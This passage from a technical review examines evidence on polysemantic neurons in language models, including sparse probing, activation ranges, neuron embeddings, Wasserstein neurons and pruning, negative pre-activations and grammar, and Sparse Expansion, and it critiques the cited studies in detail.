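| a random draw | 29 | 14% |

BERT neurons had an average of 2.5 different patterns each across four text collections. The main reason seems to be that BERT gives similar sentences similar vectors. The ten sentences that score highest in any direction often come from the same neighbourhood, so they share a topic even if the direction means nothing. Each collection also occupies its own region of the space, so the top ten sentences in a new collection come from a different neighbourhood.

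Some directions had a stable meaning. For 23% to 30% of neuron-word pairs in any one collection, the word became steadily more or less frequent as the neuron's activation rose, compared with 1.7% expected by chance. This held in all four collections for only 1.9% of pairs, but chance would give almost none.

These "neurons" are coordinates of the residual stream, which has no privileged basis, so it is unsurprising that random directions did just as well. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about how meaningful feed-forward neurons are, but it does give a good reason not to trust top examples from a single dataset, for any kind of unit.

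### Sparse probing

Probing starts from a concept and looks for the neurons that carry it. A $k$-sparse probe may use at most $k$ neurons of a layer. Gurnee and colleagues proceed as follows:

1. Label tokens or passages for the concept, for example French or not French.
2. Run the text through the model and record the layer's activations after the nonlinearity.
3. Choose $k$ neurons. A first filter keeps those whose average activation differs most between the two classes. The researchers then train a classifier, drop the neurons with the smallest coefficients, and repeat until $k$ remain. For small $k$ they can also search for the provably best subset.
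4. Train a linear classifier on these $k$ neurons alone and test it on new text.
5. Compare the results for different $k$, from 256 down to 1.

The score is F1, which combines precision (the share of flagged tokens that really have the concept) with recall (the share of tokens with the concept that the classifier flags):

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \cdot \text{precision}\cdot\text{recall}}{\text{precision}+\text{recall}}$$

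Suppose a text contains "the", the closing bracket and "maison" equally often, and we probe neurons A and B from the first section for the bracket. With $k = 1$, the best probe on neuron A flags both "the" and the bracket, so its precision is 1/2, its recall is 1 and its F1 is 0.67. The best probe on neuron B has the same F1, because neuron B also responds to "maison". With $k = 2$, the probe can add the two outputs, which gives 6 for the bracket and 3 for each of the others, and F1 rises to 1.

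Such a gap shows that no single neuron in the layer separates the concept from the rest of the data, but several neurons together do. Superposition can produce this result, but so can a combination of perfectly monosemantic neurons. Gurnee and colleagues imagine a probe for living female soccer players. If the model has one neuron for living people, one for women and one for soccer, the probe will do badly at $k = 1$ and well at $k = 3$. A broad concept such as "athlete" may also be spread over several neurons, one per sport. This case is easier to recognise because only one of those neurons is active for any given athlete.

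The absence of a gap doesn't show that a neuron is monosemantic either. In a search for neurons that detect 21 compound phrases such as "social security", many single neurons identified their phrase almost perfectly. However, the test data contrasted each phrase only with phrases that shared one of its words, and on general text the same neurons responded to a huge variety of other phrases. Another neuron identified titles of scientific papers with an F1 above 0.95, yet paper titles accounted for less than half of its activations, and section titles for the rest. The two kinds of title are related, but the score would have been just as high if the other activations had been on unrelated text.

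The better evidence for superposition comes from the neurons that the probes found. For "social security", Gurnee and colleagues show three neurons in the same layer that each also activate for many other phrases. The sum of their activations separates the phrase almost perfectly from every other combination of tokens in the data, because the other phrases that activate one neuron mostly don't activate the other two. Phrases suit this arrangement well because only one can end at a given token, so two of them never interfere by being present together.

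Repeating the single-neuron probes on random combinations of neurons tested whether the neurons' axes matter. The 50 best neurons predicted the phrases better than the 50 best random combinations, so a rotated basis probably doesn't fully explain the polysemantic neurons in these layers.

Some neurons come close to having one meaning. Several, mostly in middle layers, respond to the language or type of a text, and one in the 1-billion-parameter model is active on the word "return" only in code written in Go. There is also causal evidence for a French neuron in the smallest model. Setting it to zero raised the loss on French text by 8% and hardly affected other languages. In the largest model, which has about 524,000 neurons compared with 12,000 in the smallest, zeroing one such neuron raised the loss by only 0.2%. Even the French neuron is active on French names in English text, and a sample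 of text can always miss a rare second meaning.

The range of model sizes also allows a rough comparison of narrow and wide layers. Accidental sharing should decline with width. Probes for programming languages and for facts about people needed fewer neurons in larger models, but probes for compound phrases and parts of speech needed about as many as before. The result for phrases fits the scarcity explanation better, since a larger model can always learn more phrases. The comparison is weak evidence, because the models differ in depth as well as width, and the probes measure how many neurons carry a feature, not how many features share a neuron.

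### Dividing a neuron's responses

Several methods try to sort a neuron's responses into groups without changing the network.

The simplest method is to rank neurons by the size of their activations. In *Neurons Speak in Ranges*, Haider, Rizwan and colleagues (2025) use this to measure how often concepts share neurons. For each class of text, they rank neurons by average absolute activation and call the top 30% salient. In GPT-2, an early OpenAI model that they had fine-tuned on the classification task, the salient sets for positive and negative IMDB film reviews overlapped by more than 60%. Two random sets of this size would overlap by about 30%.

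But this is weak evidence of polysemanticity. The ranking ignores signs, so a neuron that outputs +1 for every positive review and −1 for every negative one would be salient for both classes, although it tracks a single property. A neuron with a large output on all text would also be salient for both. The ranked neurons are also coordinates of the layer's output vector, as in the BERT study.

The next step is to record the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ of a neuron's activation over all texts of one class, and to assign the class the range

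$$[\mu - 2.5\,\sigma,\; \mu + 2.5\,\sigma].$$

Within a class the activations are roughly normally distributed, so this covers almost 99% of them. (Some neurons have outputs far from a normal distribution over text in general, which Sawmya and colleagues measure with the Wasserstein distance.) To test the ranges, Haider and colleagues set a neuron to zero only when its activation falls inside the target class's range. The baseline sets the same neurons to zero on every input. Ideally the model stops recognising the target class and still recognises the others. These are the changes in accuracy, in percentage points, on a set of news articles (AG-News) and a set of encyclopedia entries (DBPedia):

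| Model and dataset | Target class, whole neurons | Target class, ranges | Other classes, whole neurons | Other classes, ranges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, AG-News | −27.1 | −26.1 | +1.2 | +1.3 |
| GPT-2, AG-News | −87.1 | −84.9 | −15.5 | −6.3 |
| GPT-2, DBPedia | −81.0 | −78.2 | −15.4 | −1.5 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, AG-News | −93.4 | −93.5 | −66.0 | −48.4 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, DBPedia | −99.2 | −98.6 | −91.2 | −66.3 |

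In GPT-2 and Llama, using ranges instead of whole neurons does less damage to the other classes and to general language ability. For the news classes, Llama's perplexity rose from 7.0 to 8.0 with ranges and to 12.8 with whole neurons. Some of this advantage is by design, because the range method changes fewer activations on texts from other classes. Even with ranges, the damage in Llama is severe.

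In BERT on DBPedia, the activation ranges of two classes overlapped by less than a quarter in 86% of comparisons. In Llama on a dataset of emotions, they overlapped by more than half in 76% of comparisons. BERT had been fine-tuned to tell the classes apart and Llama had not, so fine-tuning may account for much of BERT's clearer separation. Haider and colleagues concede that ranges can't completely disentangle the concepts.

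Activation size also can't separate two inputs that give the same output, like "the" and the bracket in neuron A. Foote (2024), in *Tackling Polysemanticity with Neuron Embeddings*, uses the individual terms of the neuron's dot product instead. If $h$ is the vector entering the layer and $w$ is the neuron's row of weights, the neuron embedding is

$$e = h \odot w.$$

The vector's entries sum to the neuron's value before the nonlinearity, excluding the bias. For neuron A, "the" gives (3, 0, 0) and the bracket gives (0, 3, 0). Both vectors sum to 3, but they are at right angles. The French determiner "le" also gives (3, 0, 0), because whether a token is French has no effect on neuron A.

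Foote applied neuron embeddings to GPT2-small. For each neuron, he collected up to 100 inputs that reached at least 75% of its maximum activation and clustered them by the angles between their embeddings. One neuron had a common behaviour and a rare one, with almost 50 examples of the common behaviour for each example of the rare one. Someone reading the top examples would very likely have missed the rare behaviour. Compared with clustering the plain vectors $h$, neuron embeddings reduced the typical distance within clusters from 0.31 to 0.21 and increased the distance between clusters from 0.63 to 0.73, where 0 means the same direction and 1 means a right angle.

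Tighter clusters are not necessarily more meaningful, though, and these figures involve no human ratings. The formula also makes the clusters depend partly on an arbitrary choice of coordinates, because rotating the residual stream would change the entries of $e$ but not their sum.

Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *NeuronScope*, leave the sorting to language models. GPT-4o reads the snippets that activate a neuron most and drafts explanations, which it then splits into single conditions such as "activates on the # symbol". A clustering algorithm groups conditions with similar wording, and each group counts as one meaning. GPT-4o then rewrites the explanation for each group up to five times, keeping the version with the best score. For the score, another model predicts the neuron's activation on new text from the explanation alone, and the score is the correlation between predicted and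 actual activations. The results for Llama 3.1 8B cover the 200 most frequently active neurons in each of four layers:

| Layer | Meanings per neuron | Score before rewriting | Score after rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5.05 | 0.453 | 0.508 |
| 10 | 5.53 | 0.334 | 0.390 |
| 20 | 4.70 | 0.464 | 0.516 |
| 31 | 4.48 | 0.364 | 0.411 |

The baseline is the same method without the rewriting, so the table shows that rewriting helps, but not whether several explanations are better than one. Liu and colleagues use only examples to compare their descriptions with those of an earlier method. The scores are also modest, since a correlation of 0.51 corresponds to about a quarter of the variance.

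### What counts as unrelated

The count of five meanings per Llama neuron may be too high. One neuron in layer 5 received six explanations: odd uses of symbols in code, the plus sign in records of code changes, the # that starts a Python comment, faulty code, unfinished code, and the start of a comment line. Many people would call this one meaning, or perhaps two. The first draft also included words like "calculate" and "compute", arguably the least related item, but the final list omits them. The same method found only 2.2 to 2.5 meanings per neuron in two smaller models, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen3 4B. The difference between the models could be real, but the count also depends on how finely GPT-4o splits its own sentences.

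Gurnee and colleagues distinguish polysemantic neurons, which respond to unrelated things such as dice and poetry, from faceted neurons, which respond to different things with a shared meaning, such as knives, forks and spoons. They admit that the distinction is subjective, and none of these methods has a formula that replaces that judgement. A count of meanings is therefore useful mainly for comparing neurons under the same procedure, and even then only if the procedure doesn't favour one of them.

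Most of this evidence is also correlational. It shows which inputs accompany a high activation, but the model may not use the neuron's response to some of them. Barez and colleagues set a causal test for polysemanticity, and the French neuron passes half of it for its one known concept. Zeroing activation ranges is also an intervention, but it changes hundreds of coordinates at once, so it can't show what any single one does.

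### Are neurons the wrong unit?

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that many researchers were too quick to conclude from polysemanticity that they should give up on neurons and study the dictionary items of SAEs instead. They looked in Llama 3.1 8B for circuits, meaning small sets of components that account for a particular behaviour. The behaviour was subject-verb agreement, where the model should give "are" a higher probability than "is" after "The parents".

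For each component, they multiplied the change in its activation when the subject switches between singular and plural by the estimated effect of its activation on the model's preference for the right verb. They kept the components with the highest products as the circuit and replaced the activation of every other component with its average. A circuit is faithful if it preserves the preference on its own, and complete if the preference disappears when they replace only the circuit's activations.

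Neurons did poorly in earlier comparisons partly because those comparisons used the output of the feed-forward block, after the down matrix, where the coordinates have no special status. Arora and colleagues instead used the values that enter the down matrix (in this model, the products of gate and up neurons), and the circuits became about 100 times smaller. A better estimate of each component's effect closed the remaining gap to SAEs. About 200 of the roughly 459,000 values per token were then enough for nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness. In a second task, going from a city to its state and then to the state's capital, Arora and colleagues found small sets of neurons for single steps, such as mapping the city to the state, and could change the model's answer by manipulating those neurons.

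They also list three drawbacks of SAEs: an SAE reconstructs activations imperfectly and leaves the rest unexplained, its items can be polysemantic themselves, and using SAEs to follow a model through training takes extra computation. Haider and colleagues provide some indirect support for the claim that SAE items can be polysemantic, since zeroing a range of an SAE item's activations did less collateral damage than zeroing the whole item.

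This is good evidence that neurons can be used to trace and control a given behaviour, but much weaker evidence that individual neurons are interpretable. The agreement sentences come from four simple templates and contain almost none of the other features a neuron might respond to, so two hundred thoroughly polysemantic neurons could form an equally sparse circuit.

SAEs are more attractive for someone who doesn't yet know what to look for, because they are meant to list a layer's features without the labelled concept that probing needs or the chosen behaviour that circuit tracing needs. Foote points to Templeton and colleagues (2024), who applied SAEs to a large commercial model and found many interpretable features. When three neurons jointly represent "social security", an SAE's dictionary can in principle give the phrase its own item, which no list of single neurons can do. One could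 find out how much this matters for the agreement circuit by running its 200 neurons on general text and counting what else they respond to.

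## Ablation: the neurons that suffer most from pruning

Zeroing the French neuron was an example of ablation, in which researchers disable part of a network and measure how much worse it performs. Sawmya and colleagues pruned small groups of neurons and found that removing weights from some neurons hurts performance far more than removing them from others. These fragile neurons have unusually shaped output distributions, which Sawmya and colleagues believe is a sign of polysemanticity. There is good evidence that the neurons are fragile, but much less that they are especially polysemantic.

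### Wasserstein distance

Suppose we run ordinary text through a model, record what one neuron computes for each token before the nonlinearity, and plot a histogram. For most feed-forward neurons the histogram looks roughly like a normal (Gaussian) distribution. For a few it has several peaks or a long, lumpy tail. To measure the difference, Sawmya and colleagues first standardise each neuron's outputs, subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation. The range of outputs varies a lot between neurons, and this step leaves only the shape to compare. The Wasserstein distance (WD) to a standard normal distribution is then

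$$\text{WD} = \int_0^1 \left|F^{-1}(q) - \Phi^{-1}(q)\right|\,dq$$

Here $F^{-1}(q)$ is the value that a share $q$ of the standardised outputs falls below, and $\Phi^{-1}(q)$ is the corresponding value for the standard normal distribution. In practice, one can sort the outputs, pair each with the normal value of the same rank, and average the gaps.

A neuron that outputs only +1 or −1, equally often, has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so standardising changes nothing. Its WD from a normal distribution is about 0.54, which is the average gap when the lower half of the normal values is paired with −1 and the upper half with +1. One Llama 2 7B neuron shown by Sawmya and colleagues is almost as far from normal, with a WD of 0.524. A randomly chosen neuron from the same model has a WD of 0.050.

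Sawmya and colleagues call the neurons with the highest WD in a layer, usually the top 3%, Wasserstein neurons. Later papers from the same group use the top 1%. In Llama 2 7B, every gate and up matrix contains neurons with a high WD, but most down matrices don't. The label also depends on the text used to measure WD. Sawmya and colleagues used WikiText-2, which consists of Wikipedia articles, and a neuron that responds only to program code could have an ordinary WD there.

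### Mapping difficulty

The second measure, mapping difficulty (MD), takes the inputs into account as well. It compares how far apart two inputs are with how far apart the neuron sends them:

$$\text{MD} = \underset{i<j}{\text{mean}}\;\frac{|y_i-y_j|\,/\,N_y}{\lVert x_i-x_j\rVert\,/\,N_x}$$

The vectors $x_i$ and $x_j$ are two inputs to the layer, and $y_i$ and $y_j$ are the neuron's outputs for them. $N_x$ is the largest distance between any two inputs, so the denominator lies between 0 and 1. $N_y$ is the median difference between pairs of outputs. If two inputs are a fifth of the maximum distance apart and their outputs differ by three times the median, the pair contributes 3/0.2 = 15. If the outputs differ by half the median, it contributes 2.5.

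Sawmya and colleagues chose the median because a few extreme outputs would determine the maximum. The mean would rise with pairs of similar inputs that have very different outputs, which are the pairs the measure should bring out.

Sawmya and colleagues call the task of separating similar inputs entanglement. In the second feed-forward block of Pythia 1.4B, a typical neuron gives similar inputs similar outputs. A Wasserstein neuron in the same layer maps some fairly similar inputs to outputs nearly at opposite ends of its range. WD and MD correlate strongly across neurons, so the researchers measure entanglement with WD, which needs only the outputs.

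Some of this correlation is probably built into the formulas. If all inputs were equally far apart, MD would be the mean output difference divided by the median one, a ratio that depends only on the shape of the output distribution. For a normal distribution, it is 1.18. If a neuron's output is normally distributed noise but is shifted up by ten times the noise's standard deviation on a tenth of all tokens, the ratio is about 2.2, even though the calculation doesn't assume that the neuron separates similar inputs. Shuffling the input distances among the pairs and recomputing MD would test how much this matters, but neither Sawmya and colleagues nor the later work on these neurons reports such a test.

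Similar work has addressed a narrower version of this worry, that WD might simply pick out lopsided or heavy-tailed distributions. Kong, Ning and colleagues (2025), in *Negative Pre-activations Differentiate Syntax*, ranked the gate neurons in each layer of Llama 3.1 8B by WD, MD, skewness (how lopsided the distribution is) and excess kurtosis, and compared the top 1% of each ranking. They used the Jaccard index, which divides the number of neurons on both lists by the number on at least one:

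| Rankings compared | Lowest layer | Highest layer |
|---|---|---|
| WD and MD | 0.67 | 0.83 |
| WD and skewness | 0.24 | 0.53 |
| WD and kurtosis | 0.08 | 0.28 |

WD clearly agrees best with MD. But the index for WD and skewness is typically about 0.45, which means the two lists share about 62% of their neurons, so many Wasserstein neurons are also among the most skewed. MD also depends on the shape of the distribution, so its agreement with WD doesn't show what the two measures have in common.

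### Pruning 3% of the neurons

For the main experiment, Sawmya and colleagues applied SparseGPT to 3% of the neurons in every feed-forward matrix of Llama 3 8B and left the rest of the model intact. They chose the 3% in five ways: by highest WD, highest mean output, highest output variance, largest average weights, or at random. Pruning the high-WD neurons raised perplexity the most, far more than pruning random ones, and this gap grew with sparsity.

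Tests of reading comprehension, factual knowledge, mathematics and general reasoning showed the same pattern. The model kept most of its abilities when random neurons were pruned, but became much worse at general reasoning and mathematics when the Wasserstein neurons were pruned. Its performance collapsed once those neurons had lost at least 95% of their weights. At 95%, the removed weights make up less than 3% of all the weights in the feed-forward blocks.

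The neurons' outputs suggest why they are hard to prune. At 90% sparsity, SparseGPT reproduced the output distribution of the ordinary Llama 2 neuron well, but not that of the neuron with a WD of 0.524. As Wasserstein neurons lost weights, their outputs became more Gaussian, while those of neurons with a low WD kept about the same shape. The outputs of all neurons also shrank towards zero. The change in shape is a little surprising, because a sum of fewer terms is usually less Gaussian. The unusual shape probably comes from many weights acting together. If it came from one or two very large weights, SparseGPT would tend to keep them, and the shape would remain.

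Wasserstein neurons don't have especially large weights. If anything, their weights are slightly smaller than average, so SparseGPT removes more of them. In one layer of Pythia 1.4B, only one neuron was in both the top 3% by WD and the top 3% by average weight. When Sawmya and colleagues pruned this layer to 80%, the top 3% by WD lost about 6% more weights than the average neuron.

The experiment measures how much pruning a neuron damages the model, and there are two possible explanations for high damage. The neuron's output may change more than that of other neurons, which would mean it needs more weights. Or the output may change by a normal amount, but the rest of the network depends on it more. Comparing with neurons of high mean and variance controls only roughly for the second possibility, since a neuron can be important without having large outputs. A better comparison would use neurons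 that cause equal damage when switched off completely. Both explanations probably apply to Wasserstein neurons. The poorly reproduced distribution at 90% sparsity suggests the first, and the grammar experiments below, which remove no weights, suggest the second.

### Keeping the fragile neurons dense

If these neurons suffer most from pruning, it seems natural to leave them alone. Sawmya and colleagues tried this on Llama 2 7B. They kept all the weights of the neurons with the highest WD and pruned the others harder, so that the overall sparsity stayed the same. These are the perplexities on WikiText-2:

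| Neurons kept dense | 50% sparsity | 60% | 70% | 80% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 6.22 | 7.42 | 12.73 | 33.26 | 366 |
| top 3% by WD | 6.26 | 8.02 | 14.70 | 40.40 | 396 |
| top 10% by WD | 6.52 | 9.23 | 19.48 | 79.53 | 8,066 |

Keeping the neurons dense made the model worse at every sparsity. With 3% kept at an overall sparsity of 70%, the remaining neurons have to go to 72.2%, and Sawmya and colleagues conclude that this extra pruning costs more than the dense neurons gain. (The last figure in the table is uninformative. If 10% of the neurons keep all their weights and the overall sparsity is 90%, every other neuron has no weights left.)

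Keeping some neurons dense may still have helped a little. With 3% kept dense, the other neurons had to be pruned to 82.5% to reach an overall sparsity of 80%. Judging by how steeply the first row rises, pruning every neuron to 82.5% would give a perplexity between 50 and 60, whereas the measured value was 40. This is only an interpolation, and keeping a random 3% of neurons dense might have helped as much. Without that comparison, the test is weak evidence about Wasserstein neurons in particular.

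Exempting a neuron from pruning entirely is also a crude way to protect it. Pruning the top 3% of neurons to 60% sparsity instead of 70% would raise the sparsity of the others to only 70.3%. Sawmya and colleagues don't report an intermediate setting like this. Another approach is to change which weights a neuron keeps instead of how many, as Kong and colleagues do in *The Sparsity Whisperer* with pruning scores derived from these neurons.

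The 3% experiment shows that removing weights from this group of neurons does the most harm, but it doesn't show that the group should be exempt from pruning. Exempting it would mean removing more weights from other neurons, which are already short of them.

### Negative outputs and grammar

Kong, Ning and colleagues investigated what Wasserstein neurons do. In models with smooth nonlinearities, much of the unusual shape of these neurons' distributions lies below zero. A ReLU would turn all negative values into zero, but GELU turns −0.75 into −0.17 and −3 into −0.004, so a neuron can still separate two inputs that both make it negative.

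For one neuron in Pythia 1.4B, Kong and colleagues drew 1,000 random pairs of tokens and picked the ten whose outputs were furthest apart relative to the distance between their inputs. Most involved function words, such as "for" and "the", or punctuation. In eight of the ten pairs, both outputs were negative, but by different amounts.

To test whether the models use these negative values, Kong and colleagues took the top 1% of gate neurons by WD in every layer of Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen3 8B. They set these neurons' negative outputs to zero just before the nonlinearity and left the positive outputs unchanged. Increasing the share of neurons to 2% doubled perplexity in Llama and Mistral, while Qwen required 5%. Doing the same to randomly chosen neurons had much less effect.

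Changes to numbers between −0.28 and 0 may do so much harm because the block multiplies them by the outputs of up neurons, which can be large.

Any ablation that makes a model predict text worse will probably also lower its scores on grammar tests, so Kong and colleagues added a control. They zeroed the negative outputs of the neurons with the lowest WD, adding more neurons until perplexity on WikiText-2 matched that of the main ablation. This took about 40% of the neurons in Llama, 50% in Mistral and 20% in Qwen.

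They used two grammar tests, both made of pairs of nearly identical sentences of which only one is grammatical. The model is right if it gives that sentence the higher probability, so guessing scores 50%. BLiMP has 67,000 pairs on a wide range of phenomena. TSE has about 350,000 pairs and concentrates on three: agreement between subject and verb, reflexive pronouns like "himself", and words like "ever" that need a negative context. Eight further benchmarks covered science questions, common sense, reading comprehension and truthfulness. The table shows the changes in accuracy in percentage points, with the last two columns averaged from the scores that Kong and colleagues list:

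| Model | BLiMP, top 1% | BLiMP, control | TSE, top 1% | TSE, control | Other tests, top 1% | Other tests, control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | −3.7 | +0.3 | −29.2 | +1.5 | −3.9 | −10.6 |
| Mistral 7B | −5.4 | −0.5 | −30.0 | +2.6 | −1.0 | −8.1 |
| Qwen3 8B | −1.9 | −1.2 | −6.2 | −2.4 | −2.0 | −1.7 |

In Llama, zeroing the negative outputs of the Wasserstein neurons cut accuracy on the grammar benchmark TSE from 84.4% to 55.2%, not far above guessing. It added about 4 points of error on the other benchmarks, while the control added 11 but left grammar intact. Kong and colleagues call this a double dissociation, a term from the study of brain injuries for when one lesion damages one ability but largely spares another, and a second lesion does the reverse. This pattern is hard to explain if one ablation is simply more harmful than the other.

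The result is just as clear in Mistral, but Qwen shows hardly any dissociation. The Wasserstein ablation hurt performance more than the control did on four of Qwen's eight non-grammatical benchmarks, and slightly more on average. Grammatical performance still fell more than other abilities, though mainly on TSE.

The control also differs from the main ablation in more than WD. It changes a huge number of neurons slightly, while the main ablation changes a few very important ones. Ablating a different 1% of neurons, equally damaging but with ordinary output distributions, might harm grammar just as much. Kong and colleagues don't test this, so ablating any small group of important neurons in the right layers could in principle produce the grammar effect.

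Several details do support a connection with grammar. In Llama, the ablation raised surprisal more than the control did mainly on determiners, auxiliaries, particles and punctuation, and not on nouns, verbs, adjectives or adverbs. When Kong and colleagues ablated four layers at a time, the early layers mattered most, and ablating just the first four raised the error on words like "ever" by 20 percentage points. Choosing the neurons by MD instead of WD gave similar results.

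The sign of the negative values matters too. When Kong and colleagues flipped it, after the nonlinearity, for the top 2% of neurons in Llama, perplexity rose from 6.5 to 2,277. They point out that flipping preserves the size of each value, but it also moves the value twice as far as setting it to zero, so more damage is to be expected, although probably not this much. Zeroing the positive outputs of the same neurons did more harm than zeroing the negative ones. Both evidently contribute to the model's performance, and the experiments show only that the negative outputs have some effect.

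Kong and colleagues are more cautious about the claim that grammar depends on pairs like "for" and "the", which have two negative outputs. Such pairs are common in Pythia, but in Llama the most separated pairs usually have one positive and one negative output. The ablation did more damage in layers with more doubly negative pairs, but setting negative outputs to zero always makes such pairs identical, so the method itself may produce some of this correlation.

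### When these neurons appear in training

Two papers found that Wasserstein neurons form early in training. EleutherAI has published the weights of the Pythia models at many stages of training, so researchers can see when a neuron acquires its unusual shape. Sawmya and colleagues followed one layer of Pythia 1.4B through 17 stages. All neurons began with a roughly Gaussian distribution, and those that would end up with the highest WD stood out within 10 to 20 billion tokens. Kong, Ning and colleagues found much the same, with a sharp rise in the first 50 billion tokens.

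They differ on how much the neurons' weights change. Sawmya and colleagues found no more change in high-WD neurons than in others, while Kong and colleagues found more change than average early in training and less later. But they measured different things:

| | Sawmya and colleagues | Kong and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Group of neurons | top 3% by final WD | top 1% by final WD |
| Measure of change | distance from the initial weights, relative to their length | change of direction since the previous stage, relative to the layer's average |
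| Finding | about the same as other neurons | faster at first, then slower |

Both findings could be right, because a neuron's distance from its initial weights depends on how much the weights have grown as well as how far they have turned. A neuron that turns early but grows little can end up as far from its initial weights as one that turns less and grows more. This would fit the slightly smaller weights of Wasserstein neurons, but neither paper tests this explanation.

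*Input differentiation via negative computation*, a workshop paper by Kong, Ning and Shavit that preceded the grammar study, reports that Wasserstein neurons are more common and learn faster in larger models. In the grammar study, the highest WD in a layer also tended to rise with model size.

Wasserstein neurons also become more important for grammar as they develop. Kong and colleagues zeroed the negative outputs of the top 5% at successive stages of Pythia 1.4B's training, and the damage on BLiMP and TSE increased with the group's average WD. The random and perplexity-matched controls showed little or no such trend. Some increase is expected because a model can only lose grammar it has already learned, but that alone would not explain why the controls showed so little.

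### Do these neurons have more meanings than others?

Sawmya and colleagues connect these findings to polysemanticity through superposition. As more features crowd into a layer, inputs with different features become more similar, and some neurons have to separate them. On this view, the crowding is worst in Wasserstein neurons, which Sawmya and colleagues believe are a manifestation of polysemanticity in real models.

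But a neuron can separate similar inputs without responding to unrelated ones. Neuron A from the first section is polysemantic because it gives the same output for two quite different inputs, "the" and a closing bracket. A neuron with a high MD gives different outputs for similar inputs, which could serve a single feature, for example if the neuron only distinguishes "for" from "the".

A more basic problem with WD is that it depends only on the distribution of a neuron's outputs. Suppose a neuron outputs 1 for determiners and 0 for everything else, and a tenth of all tokens are determiners. This neuron has one meaning, and its WD is about 0.76, higher than that of the Llama 2 neuron above, though noise in a real neuron would lower the figure. If the neuron instead outputs 1 for both determiners and brackets, and the two together make up a tenth of all tokens, it has two unrelated meanings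 but the same WD.

More meanings can even lower WD. Take a neuron that adds up several independent features, each equal to +1 or −1 with the same probability:

| Features added up | WD |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.54 |
| 2 | 0.38 |
| 4 | 0.26 |
| 100 | 0.05 |

A sum of many small independent terms approaches a normal distribution, by the central limit theorem, so the neuron with a hundred unrelated features has about the same WD as the ordinary Llama 2 neuron. A ranking by WD would put it near the bottom even though it is highly polysemantic. Real features don't meet these conditions exactly, and a polysemantic neuron can have a high WD, for example if two or three features each produce a separate peak. A high WD is therefore compatible with polysemanticity but isn't evidence for it.

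The tokens that Wasserstein neurons separate suggest, if anything, that these neurons have narrow functions. Kong, Ning and colleagues looked at several in one layer of Pythia 1.4B. One mostly separated "and" from other tokens, and three others separated numbers, punctuation and determiners respectively. Each looks like a detector for a single category. However, the examples come from the pairs that each neuron separates most, so they have the same weakness as lists of top activating texts. Any of these neurons may have other uses that such pairs don't show.

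Sawmya and colleagues can partly answer the objection because they regard every neuron as polysemantic, so they need WD only to show how hard a neuron's task is. Kong and colleagues instead call the separation of similar inputs an "orthogonal form of entanglement", complementary to the case in which several features share a neuron. Their description fits the evidence better, and accepting it means giving up the idea that WD measures polysemanticity.

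Neither paper counts the meanings of high-WD and low-WD neurons by an independent method, such as Foote's clustering of neuron embeddings. Until someone does, the safest reading is that Wasserstein neurons are fragile because the network uses them to make fine distinctions, many of them grammatical, that fewer weights can't reproduce. This is an inference from the two sets of ablations, and no single experiment has tested it directly.

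The work of Sawmya and colleagues and *Negative Pre-activations Differentiate Syntax* both passed peer review at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. But these two papers and *The Sparsity Whisperer* share several authors, and no independent group appears to have published a replication. The pruning result would be the easiest to check because the models, data and code are all public.

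## Splitting a trained layer by clusters of inputs

If a neuron needs many weights because it handles many kinds of input, a copy that receives only some of those inputs should need fewer. Sawmya and colleagues tested this idea with Sparse Expansion, which replaces each matrix in a trained feed-forward block with several pruned copies, usually 16, and sends each token to one of them. *Sparse Expansion and Neuronal Disentanglement* (Sawmya, Kong and colleagues, 2024) had first presented the method as a way to speed up language models. Pruning does much less damage when each copy handles one group of inputs. But the copies together hold far more weights than the original matrix, and it is unclear whether their neurons are simpler in any way other than needing fewer weights.

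### How Sparse Expansion works

The method treats each matrix in a feed-forward block separately:

1. Run calibration text through the model and collect the vectors that reach the matrix.
2. Reduce these vectors to fewer dimensions with principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which they vary most. This step is optional and keeps routing cheap.
3. Group the vectors with K-means. This algorithm places a chosen number of centres, assigns each vector to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average of its vectors, and repeats.
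4. Make one copy of the matrix for each cluster.
5. Prune each copy with SparseGPT, using only that cluster's vectors as calibration data.

When the model runs, it applies the same PCA to each new input, finds the nearest cluster centre, and multiplies the input by that cluster's copy of the weight matrix. The router needs no training. Each expert is a copy of a single matrix, so the same token can go to expert 3 in the gate projection and expert 11 in the down projection.

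Pruning a neuron without clustering its inputs can remove its response to some of them. Suppose a neuron has weights (1, 1), receives only the inputs (2, 0) and (0, 3), and can keep only one weight. Its dense outputs are 2 and 3. SparseGPT calculates that deleting the first weight adds a squared error of 4 and deleting the second adds 9, so it deletes the first. The neuron then outputs 0 and 3. The remaining weight can't compensate for the lost response to the first input because the two channels are orthogonal.

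With one cluster per input, the first expert keeps (1, 0) and the second keeps (0, 1). Both outputs are now exact, and the layer multiplies by only one weight per input. Together, the experts store two weights. The dense neuron also stored two and was already exact, so the split saves computation but not storage.

More generally, let $X_j$ be the inputs in cluster $j$ and $c$ the number of clusters. If every expert keeps as many weights as a single pruned copy would, the best possible errors satisfy

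$$\sum_{j=1}^{c}\;\min_{W_j}\lVert WX_j - W_jX_j\rVert^2 \;\le\; \min_{W'}\;\sum_{j=1}^{c}\lVert WX_j - W'X_j\rVert^2$$

On the left each cluster has its own sparse matrix, and on the right all clusters share one. The inequality holds because the clusters on the left could all use the same matrix. SparseGPT only approximates these minimums, and an advantage on calibration data may not carry over to new text, but almost any neuron should show some improvement.

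The inequality predicts that even neurons with a single meaning improve when split. In the small case, the first channel could indicate a plural noun and the second a plural verb. The neuron would then have just one meaning, "plural", and would still benefit from the split. This affects how to interpret the results of Sawmya and colleagues, who found that all but a tiny fraction of neurons improve and take this as a sign that every neuron is entangled to some degree.

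### What happens to individual neurons

The clearest examples are the two Llama 2 7B neurons from the previous section, an ordinary one and a Wasserstein neuron. At 90% sparsity, Sparse Expansion improved the first by 18% and the second by 77%. These percentages come from a ratio of errors:

$$\text{relative improvement} = \frac{\lVert y - y_{\text{SparseGPT}}\rVert}{\lVert y - y_{\text{Sparse Expansion}}\rVert}$$

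where $y$ contains the neuron's dense outputs. An improvement of 77% means a ratio of 1.77, so the error fell by 44%. For the ordinary neuron it fell by 15%.

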